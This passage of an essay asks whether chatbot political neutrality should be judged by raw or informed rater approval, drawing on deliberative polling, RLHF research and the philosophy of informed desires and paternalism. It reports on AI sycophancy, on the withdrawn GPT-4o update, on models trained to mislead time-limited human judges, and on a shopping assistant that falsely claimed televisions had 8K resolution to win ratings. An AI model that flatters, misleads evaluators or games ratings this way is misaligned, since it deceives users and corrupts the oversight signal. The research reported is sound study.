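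A rater who pastes a chatbot's wording into a search engine may get pages that share its slant, as happened with the false headlines. Giving raters links from both sides would be safer, and in the Resnick study this produced the closest agreement between liberals and conservatives overall. But when the researchers averaged several ratings, those from raters who searched for themselves matched the journalists better, possibly because raters who read the same links made the same mistakes. Resnick and colleagues suspect that combining the two procedures would work best.

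The hostile media effect may be weaker for short written answers than for war reporting. PARETO's raters seldom gave balanced answers very low marks, but they might have found more fault if a briefing had pointed out what each answer omitted. The Beirut study can't settle this, because its knowledgeable students had probably also cared about the conflict for years. A briefing on school vouchers can inform raters without making them care about the issue, and nobody knows whether knowledge alone would make them judge answers more harshly.

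Even very well-informed raters would not agree completely. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, experts judged which way AI answers leaned politically, and their agreement was 0.65 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI answers about the news, found relatively low agreement among experts even on factual accuracy. One claim they could reasonably dispute was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could know the same facts and still disagree about whether those facts justify the word "most".

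## How would the neutral answer change if raters were informed?

Informing raters could raise or lower their ratings of an answer, and the experiments on news articles, debates and television coverage offer evidence of both. Under the approval test, the neutral answer would change only if ratings shifted enough for a different answer to win.

### An example in which the winner changes

Suppose a chatbot could give three answers to a question about raising the minimum wage to $15. Side 1 opposes the raise and side 2 supports it. Answer A gives each side a polite paragraph with few facts. Answer B also makes both cases but includes good evidence that earlier increases eliminated fewer jobs than opponents tend to claim. Answer C argues only against the raise. A's raw scores are PARETO's averages for the balanced answer, and C's are its averages for the conservative answer. All the other numbers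 and B's evidence are invented.

| Answer | Raw, side 1 | Raw, side 2 | Gap | Informed, side 1 | Informed, side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bland balance | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| B: balance with unwelcome evidence | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| C: one-sided | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

On the raw scores, all three answers are on the Pareto frontier, because switching between any two pleases one side more and the other less. A has the smallest gap between the two sides' scores, so it is the neutral answer.

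Suppose everyone reads a balanced briefing before rating. Opponents of the raise learn that B's evidence is sound, and their approval of B rises from 0.52 to 0.66. Both sides notice how little A contains and rate it lower. Even the opponents like C less, because they now know what it leaves out. B scores higher than A and C with both sides, so it is the only answer on the frontier, even though its gap is wider than A's.

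A's own decline supplied half of the change needed to remove it from the frontier. If A had kept its raw scores, the opponents' approval of B would have had to rise by 0.16. Because their approval of A fell by 0.08, a rise of 0.08 was enough.

A weaker briefing might leave the winner unchanged. If every score moved only half as far, opponents would give A 0.64 and B 0.59, and A would still win because of its small gap. B wins only once the scores have moved about 73 percent of the way. A developer who tried a short briefing and got the same winner could wrongly conclude that information makes no difference, so comparing the scores is safer than comparing only the winners.

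If the briefing lowered every score by 0.10, the frontier, the gaps and the result would stay the same. But if it lowered only the opponents' scores by 0.10, perhaps because they now noticed more omissions, as the more knowledgeable students did in the Beirut study, the test would shift in their favour. Their approval of A would fall to 0.58 while the supporters' stayed at 0.69. An answer that leaned slightly against the raise, with raw scores of 0.72 from opponents and 0.63 from supporters, would now score 0.62 and 0.63 and win. Because a test of equal approval favours whichever side is harder to please, the answer that wins after a briefing is not always better than the one that won before.

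### When people change sides

Information can also change which side people are on. In another invented example, each side starts with 100 people, and 20 people move from side 1 to side 2 after a briefing and discussion. Everyone then rates two answers, D and E. All 20 people who moved approve of D, as do 40 of the 80 who stayed on side 1 and 70 of the 100 who started on side 2. In the same three groups, 8, 50 and 62 people approve of E.

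| Answer | Side 1, by first position | Side 2, by first position | Side 1, by final position | Side 2, by final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60 of 100 (60%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| E | 58 of 100 (58%) | 62 of 100 (62%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 70 of 120 (58%) |

Both halves of the table use the same ratings, but the winner depends on how researchers group people. If they group people by their first position, both sides prefer D, so E is not on the frontier and D wins. If they group people by their final position, side 1 prefers E and side 2 prefers D, so both answers are on the frontier. E then wins because its gap is about 4 points, while D's is 25.

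Shifts of this size have happened, for example among Democrats who discussed the $15 minimum wage at America in One Room. The problem is probably smaller for informed approval than for deliberated approval, because people in the Tanzanian experiment who only watched a documentary kept their opinions.

A test with a briefing therefore needs a rule for whether to group raters by their first or final positions, and the best rule depends on the purpose. To measure how a briefing changes ratings, researchers should use first positions. Random assignment makes the briefed and unbriefed groups alike at the start, but the briefing then moves some raters to the other side. If raters were grouped by final position, side 1's approval of D could appear to fall from 60 to 50 percent even if the briefing had changed nobody's rating of D.

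Grouping raters by their final positions fits the definition better when choosing the neutral answer. The 20 people who moved no longer hold side 1's view, so they are poor judges of whether an answer represents it. But the evidence did not persuade the 80 who remain, and equal approval gives them as much weight as the other 120. If 95 people had moved, the remaining five would have half the weight. A minimum size for a side would prevent this. Researchers should also choose the grouping before they see any ratings, so that they cannot pick the one that produces the winner they prefer.

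### What happens when developers train on approval

A developer could use approval to train a chatbot as well as to test one. Many developers already do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

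Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this process can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. In the usual method, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other.

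Suppose raters choose bland answer A over informative answer B 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot initially gives each answer half the time. With *β* = 1, training makes it give A 60 percent of the time. With *β* = 5, the odds become 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, and it gives A 88 percent of the time. With *β* = 10, it gives B only 2 percent of the time.

Raters' ignorance causes this harm when an omission they can't detect also makes the answer smoother or more agreeable. They then reward the pleasant effect without penalizing the omission. If the omission has no such effect, it earns the answer no extra reward.

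The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples, agreement with the false belief became more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Training on approval can therefore also reduce flattery, if raters prefer corrections.

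### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

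Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The users gave something close to raw approval, and the more experienced testers were right to be uneasy. However, this was one product launch, not an experiment, and OpenAI changed several things at once. It also described its explanation as an early assessment.

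Thumbs-up ratings also differ from the approval test because they come from the person who asked the question, so a chatbot can earn them by telling opponents of the minimum wage one thing and supporters another. In the approval test, both sides rate the same answer, so flattering one side lowers the other side's approval. But an answer can still win equal approval if both sides overlook the same fault or enjoy its vague politeness, which is why Answer A wins the raw test in the first example.

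### How much do people reward flattery?

People's preference for agreement seems weaker than the GPT-4o story suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human preferences. In the first, crowdworkers compared answers as if they had written the requests themselves. They preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points among visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

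Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was right. But on contested moral claims, which are closest to political questions, the differences were larger: 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the collections differ partly because each asked different people to make a different kind of judgement. If so, raters' instructions could matter as well as the information they are given.

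*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that tested people's reactions more directly. Two hundred people discussed three policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. On a separate test of factual questions, in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6 percent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

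The people in the policy discussions rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and they trusted it less than the version without instructions. Raw approval can therefore mislead, because the most reliable version got the worst ratings. But the discussions were about opinions, so these people may never have seen the errors that separated the versions on the factual test. They also rated the sycophantic versions no better than the one without instructions, so they seemed to dislike being challenged more than they liked extra flattery.

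Raters may also fail to notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one of them sycophantic. Most could not tell the two apart in style, and they rated both highly. A briefing on the minimum wage would not necessarily help raters notice flattery, since it would cover the policy and not the chatbot's tendency to flatter.

Flattery may in turn affect the raters. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics and found that talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. If more certain people are also less willing to approve of the other side's case, a chatbot trained on their ratings could gradually make people less likely to approve of balanced answers. Nobody has shown such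 a cycle in the approval test, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions.

Removing human ratings from training would not remove sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. After the models had learned from example answers, but before they were trained on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the opinion test, which includes politics, it raised two models' scores by 2.2 and 7.2 points and left the third's unchanged.

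Different kinds of sycophancy may arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models from before and after the later stages of training. After their initial training on large amounts of text, the models already deferred to claims in the question. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects mostly appeared later. An approval test that scores only the first answer would miss this tendency in a chatbot that gives a balanced answer on gun control and then abandons it when the user complains.

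### Training with judges who can't check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing, which is another way besides flattery to win approval from people who lack information. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether the model's answers were correct. After the model was trained, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long stories and by 18.3 percent on programming problems.

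Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with this experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward model judged answers about stories without seeing the stories, so it could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model in training saw only the opening of each story. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly.

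Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated one part of the experiment with the full stories and a newer model. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, but accuracy stayed close to chance when they cut the text again and kept the newer model. They did not repeat the part with human judges. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defend withholding the stories from the reward model, arguing that real people don't have time to check a long text.

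The original percentages are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. The repeat is useful evidence about informed approval, because the same method produced a much more accurate model when the full text was available. But the judge and the model in training both got the text, so the repeat can't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed judge.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from customers simulated by a language model, varying only when the customers gave their ratings. When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but its advice became less useful, until they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When customers rated the assistant after learning what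 they had bought, training made its advice more useful. In a later study, real people also did better with the assistant trained on delayed ratings.

This is the closest parallel to training on raw and informed approval, but it is easier to check whether a television has 8K resolution than whether an answer about abortion is fair. The result is most relevant to the factual parts of political answers, such as an estimate of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate.

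### An experiment with PARETO's answers

Researchers could measure the effect of information by reusing PARETO's questions and answers. They would ask each person the canonical question, then assign people at random to one of three groups. One group would rate an answer without a briefing, another would read a balanced briefing before rating, and the third would read the briefing and discuss the issue with people from the other side before rating. Everyone would answer the canonical question again at the end, so the researchers could group the ratings by people's initial or final answers.

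The group without a briefing should read an equally long text on an unrelated subject. Otherwise, a difference between the groups' ratings could come from tiredness or from feeling prepared. A short quiz would show whether the briefing taught raters anything. The briefing should cover the issue without mentioning the answers, because a text that pointed out each answer's omissions would practically determine the ratings.

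The number of raters depends on how much ratings vary. For a standard deviation *σ* and a change *δ* in the average score, an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

raters from each side in each group. If the standard deviation is 0.3, which is an assumption that PARETO's data could check, detecting a change of 0.05 takes about 565. With two sides and three groups, that makes 3,390 people.

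This is enough to detect a change in one side's approval. The approval test also depends on the gap between the sides, and detecting a change of 0.05 in that gap takes twice as many people, or about 6,780. The discussion group would need to be even larger, because people who talk to each other influence each other's ratings. If each discussion had five people from each side, and ratings on the same side within a discussion had a correlation of 0.05, that group would need about 20 percent more people.

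These numbers are for one kind of answer. A person who rated a second answer on the same issue would already have learned something from the first, so comparing three kinds of answer could take three times as many people. That is feasible for an online survey like PARETO, but very expensive for discussions, which would need several times as many people as America in One Room. It would make sense to start by comparing the groups with and without a briefing, then add discussions on a few issues where the briefing had an effect or where many people changed sides.

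The researchers would have to add answers like B to PARETO's eight, because none of the eight was written to include strong evidence that one side would rather not hear. They could also write pairs of answers that are identical except that one leaves out an important finding. These pairs would test Stray and colleagues' hope that equal approval will push chatbots towards factual answers. If people without a briefing gave both versions the same score and briefed people preferred the complete one, raw approval would not have that effect.

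Stray and colleagues also suggest extending their study by having language models imitate the raters and checking the imitations against PARETO's results. A model could read a briefing in seconds and would cost almost nothing. But PARETO's raters had no briefing, so matching their scores would not show that the model could predict how informed people would rate the same answers.

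## Does approval given after learning have more authority?

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that the briefing changed the winner. The same question would then have two neutral answers, one by raw approval and one by informed approval, and collecting more ratings couldn't settle which to use. The choice depends on what gives people's approval its authority. Philosophers have long argued about this, though mostly when discussing what makes a person's life go well.

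### Approving by mistake

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin. Williams thought it odd to say that this person has a reason to drink the mixture, even though the person thinks so. In *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, Tyndal uses the case to show that people can be wrong about their own reasons.

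Raters can make the same kind of mistake. An opponent of a $15 minimum wage may approve of an answer because they believe it gives the best evidence for their side, when it has left that evidence out. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a desire based on a false picture as a desire for the option as the person imagines it, not really for the option as it is. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail.

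Raters are better placed than this woman because they can see the whole answer. Most people who liked a balanced answer in PARETO praised its tone, and a briefing on the minimum wage could not show them that they had misjudged it. Information can expose a mistake only where approval depends on something outside the text, such as whether a figure is correct or whether a stronger argument exists. So the argument from mistakes supports informed approval on accuracy and omissions, but hardly at all on style.

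### Informed desires

Informed-desire theories apply a similar idea to a whole life. On these theories, what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by repeatedly and vividly confronting them with relevant information to see which survive. Peter Railton imagined a fully informed adviser. As Shemmer (2011) summarises the view in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The adviser has to consider my situation because my needs differ from those of my fully informed self. For example, someone who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but would want their lost self to want one.

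Other versions require less knowledge. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, cites James Griffin for the idea of preferences that people can actually form from accurate information and careful judgement. Fumagalli defends theories based on these preferences and rejects those that require complete information and unlimited intelligence.

These are theories of well-being, and an answer can represent a side fairly without doing its members any good. The theories support informed approval only if their reason for correcting desires also applies to ratings, and David Enoch has questioned whether they have a good reason at all. Enoch's argument, as Sobel presents it, compares desires to a watch. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right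 and charging the battery would be pointless.

The approval test faces the same challenge, because Stray treats the survey result as the ground truth about whether an answer is neutral. If approval makes an answer neutral, it is unclear why raters should be briefed first. If a briefing helps raters detect neutrality that exists whether or not they approve, someone should be able to say what that neutrality is.

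Sobel replies that information can improve people's understanding of an option without anyone deciding in advance what they should prefer. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester varies the order of the flavours and has them cleanse their palate between tastings, but doesn't need a theory of which flavour is right. Similarly, a researcher can make sure raters know whether an answer's job figures are correct without having decided which answer is neutral.

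A simpler defence, which Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin, takes people's basic aims as given and uses information only to work out how to achieve them. If raters want an answer to represent their side fairly, a briefing can help them judge whether it does. This defence works best with Stray's original question about fair representation, because people who merely approve of an answer may only have wanted something pleasant to read.

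### Informed preferences as a goal for AI

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that developers might align an AI with, and finds problems with each.

| Goal | The AI does... | A problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something harmful or misinformed |
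| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may choose badly, or expect too little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | I may still want to harm myself or others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | My interests may conflict with other people's |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as I or my society see it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

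Informed approval corresponds to informed preferences. Raw approval is closest to revealed preferences, although raters state it in a survey rather than reveal it through their choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, partly because preferences can be misinformed or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that people have lowered to fit what they expect to get. For example, gun owners who expect contempt from the media might approve of an answer simply because it is polite. A briefing that included their side's best arguments could lead them to expect more.

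Gabriel thinks following informed preferences would avoid many errors, but also cites David Hume's view that full information is compatible with any aim, including harming other people. Raters who don't want the other side included at all could still feel that way no matter how much they read.

Most of Gabriel's discussion of the six goals concerns one person and one AI. For people with different moral beliefs, Gabriel looks for fair principles they could all endorse on reflection. Giving two sides equal weight might be such a principle, but it needs a separate argument. Informed approval can provide better scores for the formula, but it can't show that the formula is fair.

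### What the public would think

James Fishkin's case for deliberation concerns public opinion, not well-being. Fishkin and Luskin argue that the typical respondent to an ordinary poll has barely thought about the question and gives a "top-of-the-head" reply. They claim only that the result of a Deliberative Poll has "some recommending force" for policymakers and other citizens.

They report two patterns that support this claim. The participants who know the most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion. And participants' policy opinions become easier to predict from their values and factual beliefs after deliberation. The second pattern is more relevant to authority, because it suggests that participants have worked out what their own values imply. But participants might also have learned which opinion people with their values usually hold, and adopted it.

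The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises the concern that if participants change their minds, many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result and may not feel represented by it. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) responds that everyone belongs to the public from which the sample comes, and that the result represents what this public would think under good conditions.

In the article's own example, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy online in 2021, and their opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from about 35 percent to 55 percent or more. A Republican who did not take part could reasonably say that the participants no longer represented people like them. An answer that the participants considered fair to Republicans might seem unfair to most Republicans.

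### Is the informed self still the same person?

The main philosophical objections to informed-desire theories concern the requirement of full information. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare all the lives I could lead, my informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences rule out others. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

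*Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument, describes two ways an informed self could experience the lives it compares. It could live them one after another, but the earlier lives would affect its experience of the later ones. Or it could forget each life before starting the next, but its verdicts from different lives might conflict.

In a related objection, Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed might change my motives so much that the informed person's judgement would have no authority over me. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fumagalli quotes, says a self with a radically different brain is "a different individual altogether". Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that my motives can include ideals about what kind of person to become, so my present self could welcome some of these changes. In 2009, Sobel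 still considered informed desires the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being, despite the 1994 criticism.

A briefing avoids the worst of these problems. A rater who reads ten pages on the minimum wage still has the same memories, job and friends. The informed rater also gives an actual rating, so nobody has to guess what an imaginary one would say. Shemmer argues that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. Raters who have read and understood a briefing meet that condition, because they have received the information.

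The problem of order remains, on a smaller scale, within the briefing. Suppose opponents of the minimum wage give an answer a rating of 0.70 when their side's case comes first and 0.60 when it comes second. Researchers can give each version to half the opponents and report an average of 0.65. This prevents the order from favouring one side, but the 0.10 difference would still mean that the ratings depended on something besides the information.

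As with the first kiss, people who have read a briefing can no longer find out how an answer reads to someone who hasn't. They may mark down a clear introduction because it tells them nothing new, even though most of the chatbot's users need one. A better question for them, based on Railton's adviser, is whether they would have wanted this answer before they read the briefing.

If approval requires only modest information, someone must decide how much is enough, a problem that full information doesn't have. Gerald Gaus thinks we can attribute to people only the reasons they could reach with a respectable amount of good reasoning. For him, a justification that only a far more knowledgeable version of me could accept doesn't justify anything to me. But Tyndal points out that Gaus never says which information people should have to look up. Twenty minutes on a medical website may be a fair demand,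 but mastering electromagnetic theory isn't.

Fumagalli accepts that being informed is a matter of degree and that the right amount of information varies with the person and the choice. That is reasonable when assessing welfare, but awkward for a test that must produce one winner. Two accurate briefings of different lengths could lead to different winners, and the idea of informed approval gives no basis for preferring one over the other.

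### The people who have to trust the system

The case for uninformed approval starts from Stray and colleagues' view that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust. Whether people trust a chatbot depends on what they believe now, not on what they would believe after a briefing. Similarly, a mediator can do little for parties who walk out on the first day, even if they would have recognised the mediator's fairness after studying all the files.

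In the minimum wage example, the briefing raised opponents' approval of answer B, which contained unwelcome evidence, from 0.52 to 0.66. If only one opponent in ten had read the briefing, their average approval would be about 0.53. A developer who released B because informed raters preferred it would give most opponents an answer they liked much less than the bland answer A.

People who haven't studied an issue might trust an answer more if they knew that informed raters approved of it. Fishkin and Luskin note that citizens take cues from ordinary polls and argue that Deliberative Polls offer better ones. A chatbot could tell users that people on their side had studied the issue and found the answer fair. Stray planned a related test in 2025 that would show people answers with and without a description of the neutrality rule and ask whether they considered the procedure legitimate. If such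 a description raised trust, developers could choose answers by informed approval and lose fewer uninformed users. But people who distrust the developer may also distrust its account of what the informed raters thought.

The argument from trust also proves less about neutrality than it seems to. Victims trust confidence tricksters, so a high approval score can't show that an answer deserves trust. Trust doesn't always require neutrality either. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator with close ties to the conflict can sometimes be effective, and suggest that future research could consider an AI that openly favours one view but is still widely trusted. And if people trust an answer because they haven't noticed an omission, they may stop trusting it when a newspaper reports the omission. Informed approval could therefore be a better predictor of lasting trust, at least where the omission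 is likely to become known.

### What raters know from experience

Raw raters may not know the research, but they may know things that a briefing leaves out. Stray mentions standpoint epistemology, the study of how social position affects what people know, to explain why people bring different knowledge, experience and priorities to a political question. A restaurant worker may know that managers respond to higher wages by changing shifts at short notice, which an estimate of total job losses wouldn't show. The worker's objection that an answer misses what matters to people on their side would therefore be evidence about the answer.

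A briefing could lead raters to discount this experience in favour of the printed figures. Sobel counts an accurate sense of what an option is like to live with as information, so by that standard the raters would become less well informed in one respect. But most raters have no special experience of most issues, and raw approval averages the restaurant worker's rating with those of many people who have never worked for the minimum wage.

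Deliberation lets people share what they know from experience, but the political scientist Lynn Sanders argues that public discussion favours certain groups. Fishkin and Luskin reply that changes of opinion in their polls had almost nothing to do with participants' social background, and that most participants thought no small group had dominated. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that people used what poorer or less articulate participants told them.

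### If the new opinion fades

Most of the changes in policy opinion after America in One Room had faded ten months later. Whether deliberated opinions therefore deserve less weight depends on why the changes faded. Someone who forgets why they changed their mind about the minimum wage may still have been right to change it, just as forgetting the proof of a theorem is no reason to think the theorem false. But if people remember the arguments and return to their old opinion after further thought, their later judgement may be the more considered one. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people in a follow-up survey what they remember as well as what they think.

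Some effects do last. A year after the climate discussions, participants who said climate was more important to their vote were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress. In the control group, climate's importance made hardly any difference. The two groups did not differ in this way on crime, which participants had not discussed. The discussions seem to have helped people connect an issue with their vote. But they may also have changed which people considered climate important, so the comparison doesn't show exactly what caused the difference.

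Forgetting what was learned matters more for trust than for the argument that learning corrects mistakes. If an answer's figures are wrong, they are still wrong after a rater forgets that they are. But a developer who relies on briefed users to trust an answer will lose that trust as those users forget the briefing.

### Factual errors and differences of value

The case for giving informed approval more authority is strongest when raters are wrong about facts. If opponents reject an answer because they think its job figures are invented, and the figures are accurate, correcting that mistake serves their interest in a truthful answer. But if they reject it because they value an employer's freedom more than a worker's pay, they haven't made a mistake that a briefing could correct.

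But values and facts are hard to separate, even on PARETO's issues, which include carbon taxes. At the climate event, the people who had most opposed climate policies changed their answers most on four factual statements about climate change. Participants also became more worried about the environment. Increases in both belief and worry were associated with greater support for climate policies, more strongly among participants than in the control group. The surveys measured all these changes at the same time, so they can't show that new beliefs caused the new opinions. But the results suggest that part of a dispute over carbon taxes may be factual, and that information can change how people feel about a problem as well as what they know.

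Many disagreements about neutrality also fall between fact and value. Two raters can accept the same estimate of job losses and disagree about whether it belongs in the first sentence or the last. Stray argues that the facts can't determine which facts matter most. Briefing both raters on the estimate therefore can't settle how prominent it should be.

### When the two kinds of approval disagree

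The strength of the arguments depends on which way the ratings change. If people like an answer until they learn what it left out, their first approval was a mistake by their own standards. The argument from trust does little to defend that answer, because the trust depends on people not finding out about the omission.

If people dislike an answer until a briefing shows them that its evidence is sound, their first reaction was also a mistake, but here the argument from trust still applies. Most people on that side will go on distrusting the answer, even if a briefing would change their minds. Fishkin's argument gives them a reason to reconsider, but it doesn't entitle a developer to tell them that their side already approves.

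When informed raters have the facts right but still disagree about what an answer should emphasise, their knowledge gives neither side's rating more authority. The argument for weighing the two sides equally then needs a basis other than the raters' knowledge.

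## Is it paternalistic to prefer informed approval?

A developer might release the minimum wage answer with the unwelcome evidence because briefed raters approved of it. Opponents of the raise who haven't read a briefing could then complain that the developer is being paternalistic by deciding what they ought to like. Whether they are right depends on exactly what the developer did.

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good. A standard example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own safety.

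In 1991, Alvin Goldman applied the idea of paternalism to what people know and believe. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, describes Goldman's main example, American courts that sometimes keep evidence from jurors because it would probably mislead them. Goldman called this epistemic paternalism. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, finds a definition based on withholding evidence too narrow, because people can also interfere by giving someone unwanted information or choosing the order in which they learn things. Jackson's own definition covers any intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for the sake of their knowledge or understanding.

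A developer who prefers informed approval might do any of four things:

- brief raters and then let them rate as they like
- throw away the ratings of people who have not read the briefing
- estimate how people would rate an answer if they were informed, without informing them
- give every user the answer that informed raters approved

### Briefing the raters

Raters who agree to read a briefing have consented to it, and they can still give an answer any rating they like. Dworkin does not think a warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's autonomy, and a briefing on the minimum wage is much like that label. Jackson places handing someone a pamphlet near the innocent end of a range that has brainwashing and threats at the other end. The briefing also falls outside Dworkin's definition of paternalism, which requires that the person's own good be the only reason for the act,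 because it is mainly for the benefit of the chatbot's users.

Even people who object to most paternalism usually accept something like a briefing. Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism, the view that when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may inform them or point out flaws in their reasoning but must respect the choice that follows. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a person about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can explain the danger, perhaps because they share no language, a soft paternalist would hold the person back just long enough to find out whether they know about it. Someone who knows may still cross. By the same principle, if an opponent of the minimum wage reads the briefing and still gives the answer the lowest possible rating, the researcher has to record that rating.

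Consent requires raters to know what they are agreeing to. Jackson mentions patients who would rather not learn about their own medical condition, and a rater on abortion might likewise prefer not to read certain details. Researchers should describe the briefing before people sign up, because no one can unread it afterwards. A briefing that deliberately leaves out facts to push ratings in one direction would be manipulation, even if raters had agreed to read it. But the paternalism objection fails if the briefing is honest and raters have agreed to read it.

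### Throwing away the other ratings

Discarding the ratings of unbriefed people looks more like a judge keeping evidence from jurors, which Pritchard, following Goldman, notes mainly benefits the defendants. Similarly, if discarding ratings helps anyone, it helps the users, while the raters lose only their influence over the result. This does not fit Dworkin's definition well and is closer to what he calls impure paternalism, as when a government stops companies from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers from a risk they have chosen. The developer would be ignoring some people's ratings to protect others from an answer they would have liked.

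The more serious objection concerns authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that they should therefore rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, if briefed raters are better judges of an answer about the minimum wage, that does not by itself entitle them to decide what everyone else will read.

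Estlund gives a further reason for caution in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan. Educated people may share biases that nobody has thought to check for. Researchers now know to adjust for race, class, gender and religion, but other traits that accompany education could still distort judgement. Estlund's argument requires only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such biases, and he does not claim that they exist. This is because expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise.

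This worry applies directly if raters choose whether to read the briefing. Those who finish ten pages on wages and employment may be more patient than others, or more trusting of economists. Opponents of the raise could reasonably refuse to let such people speak for them.

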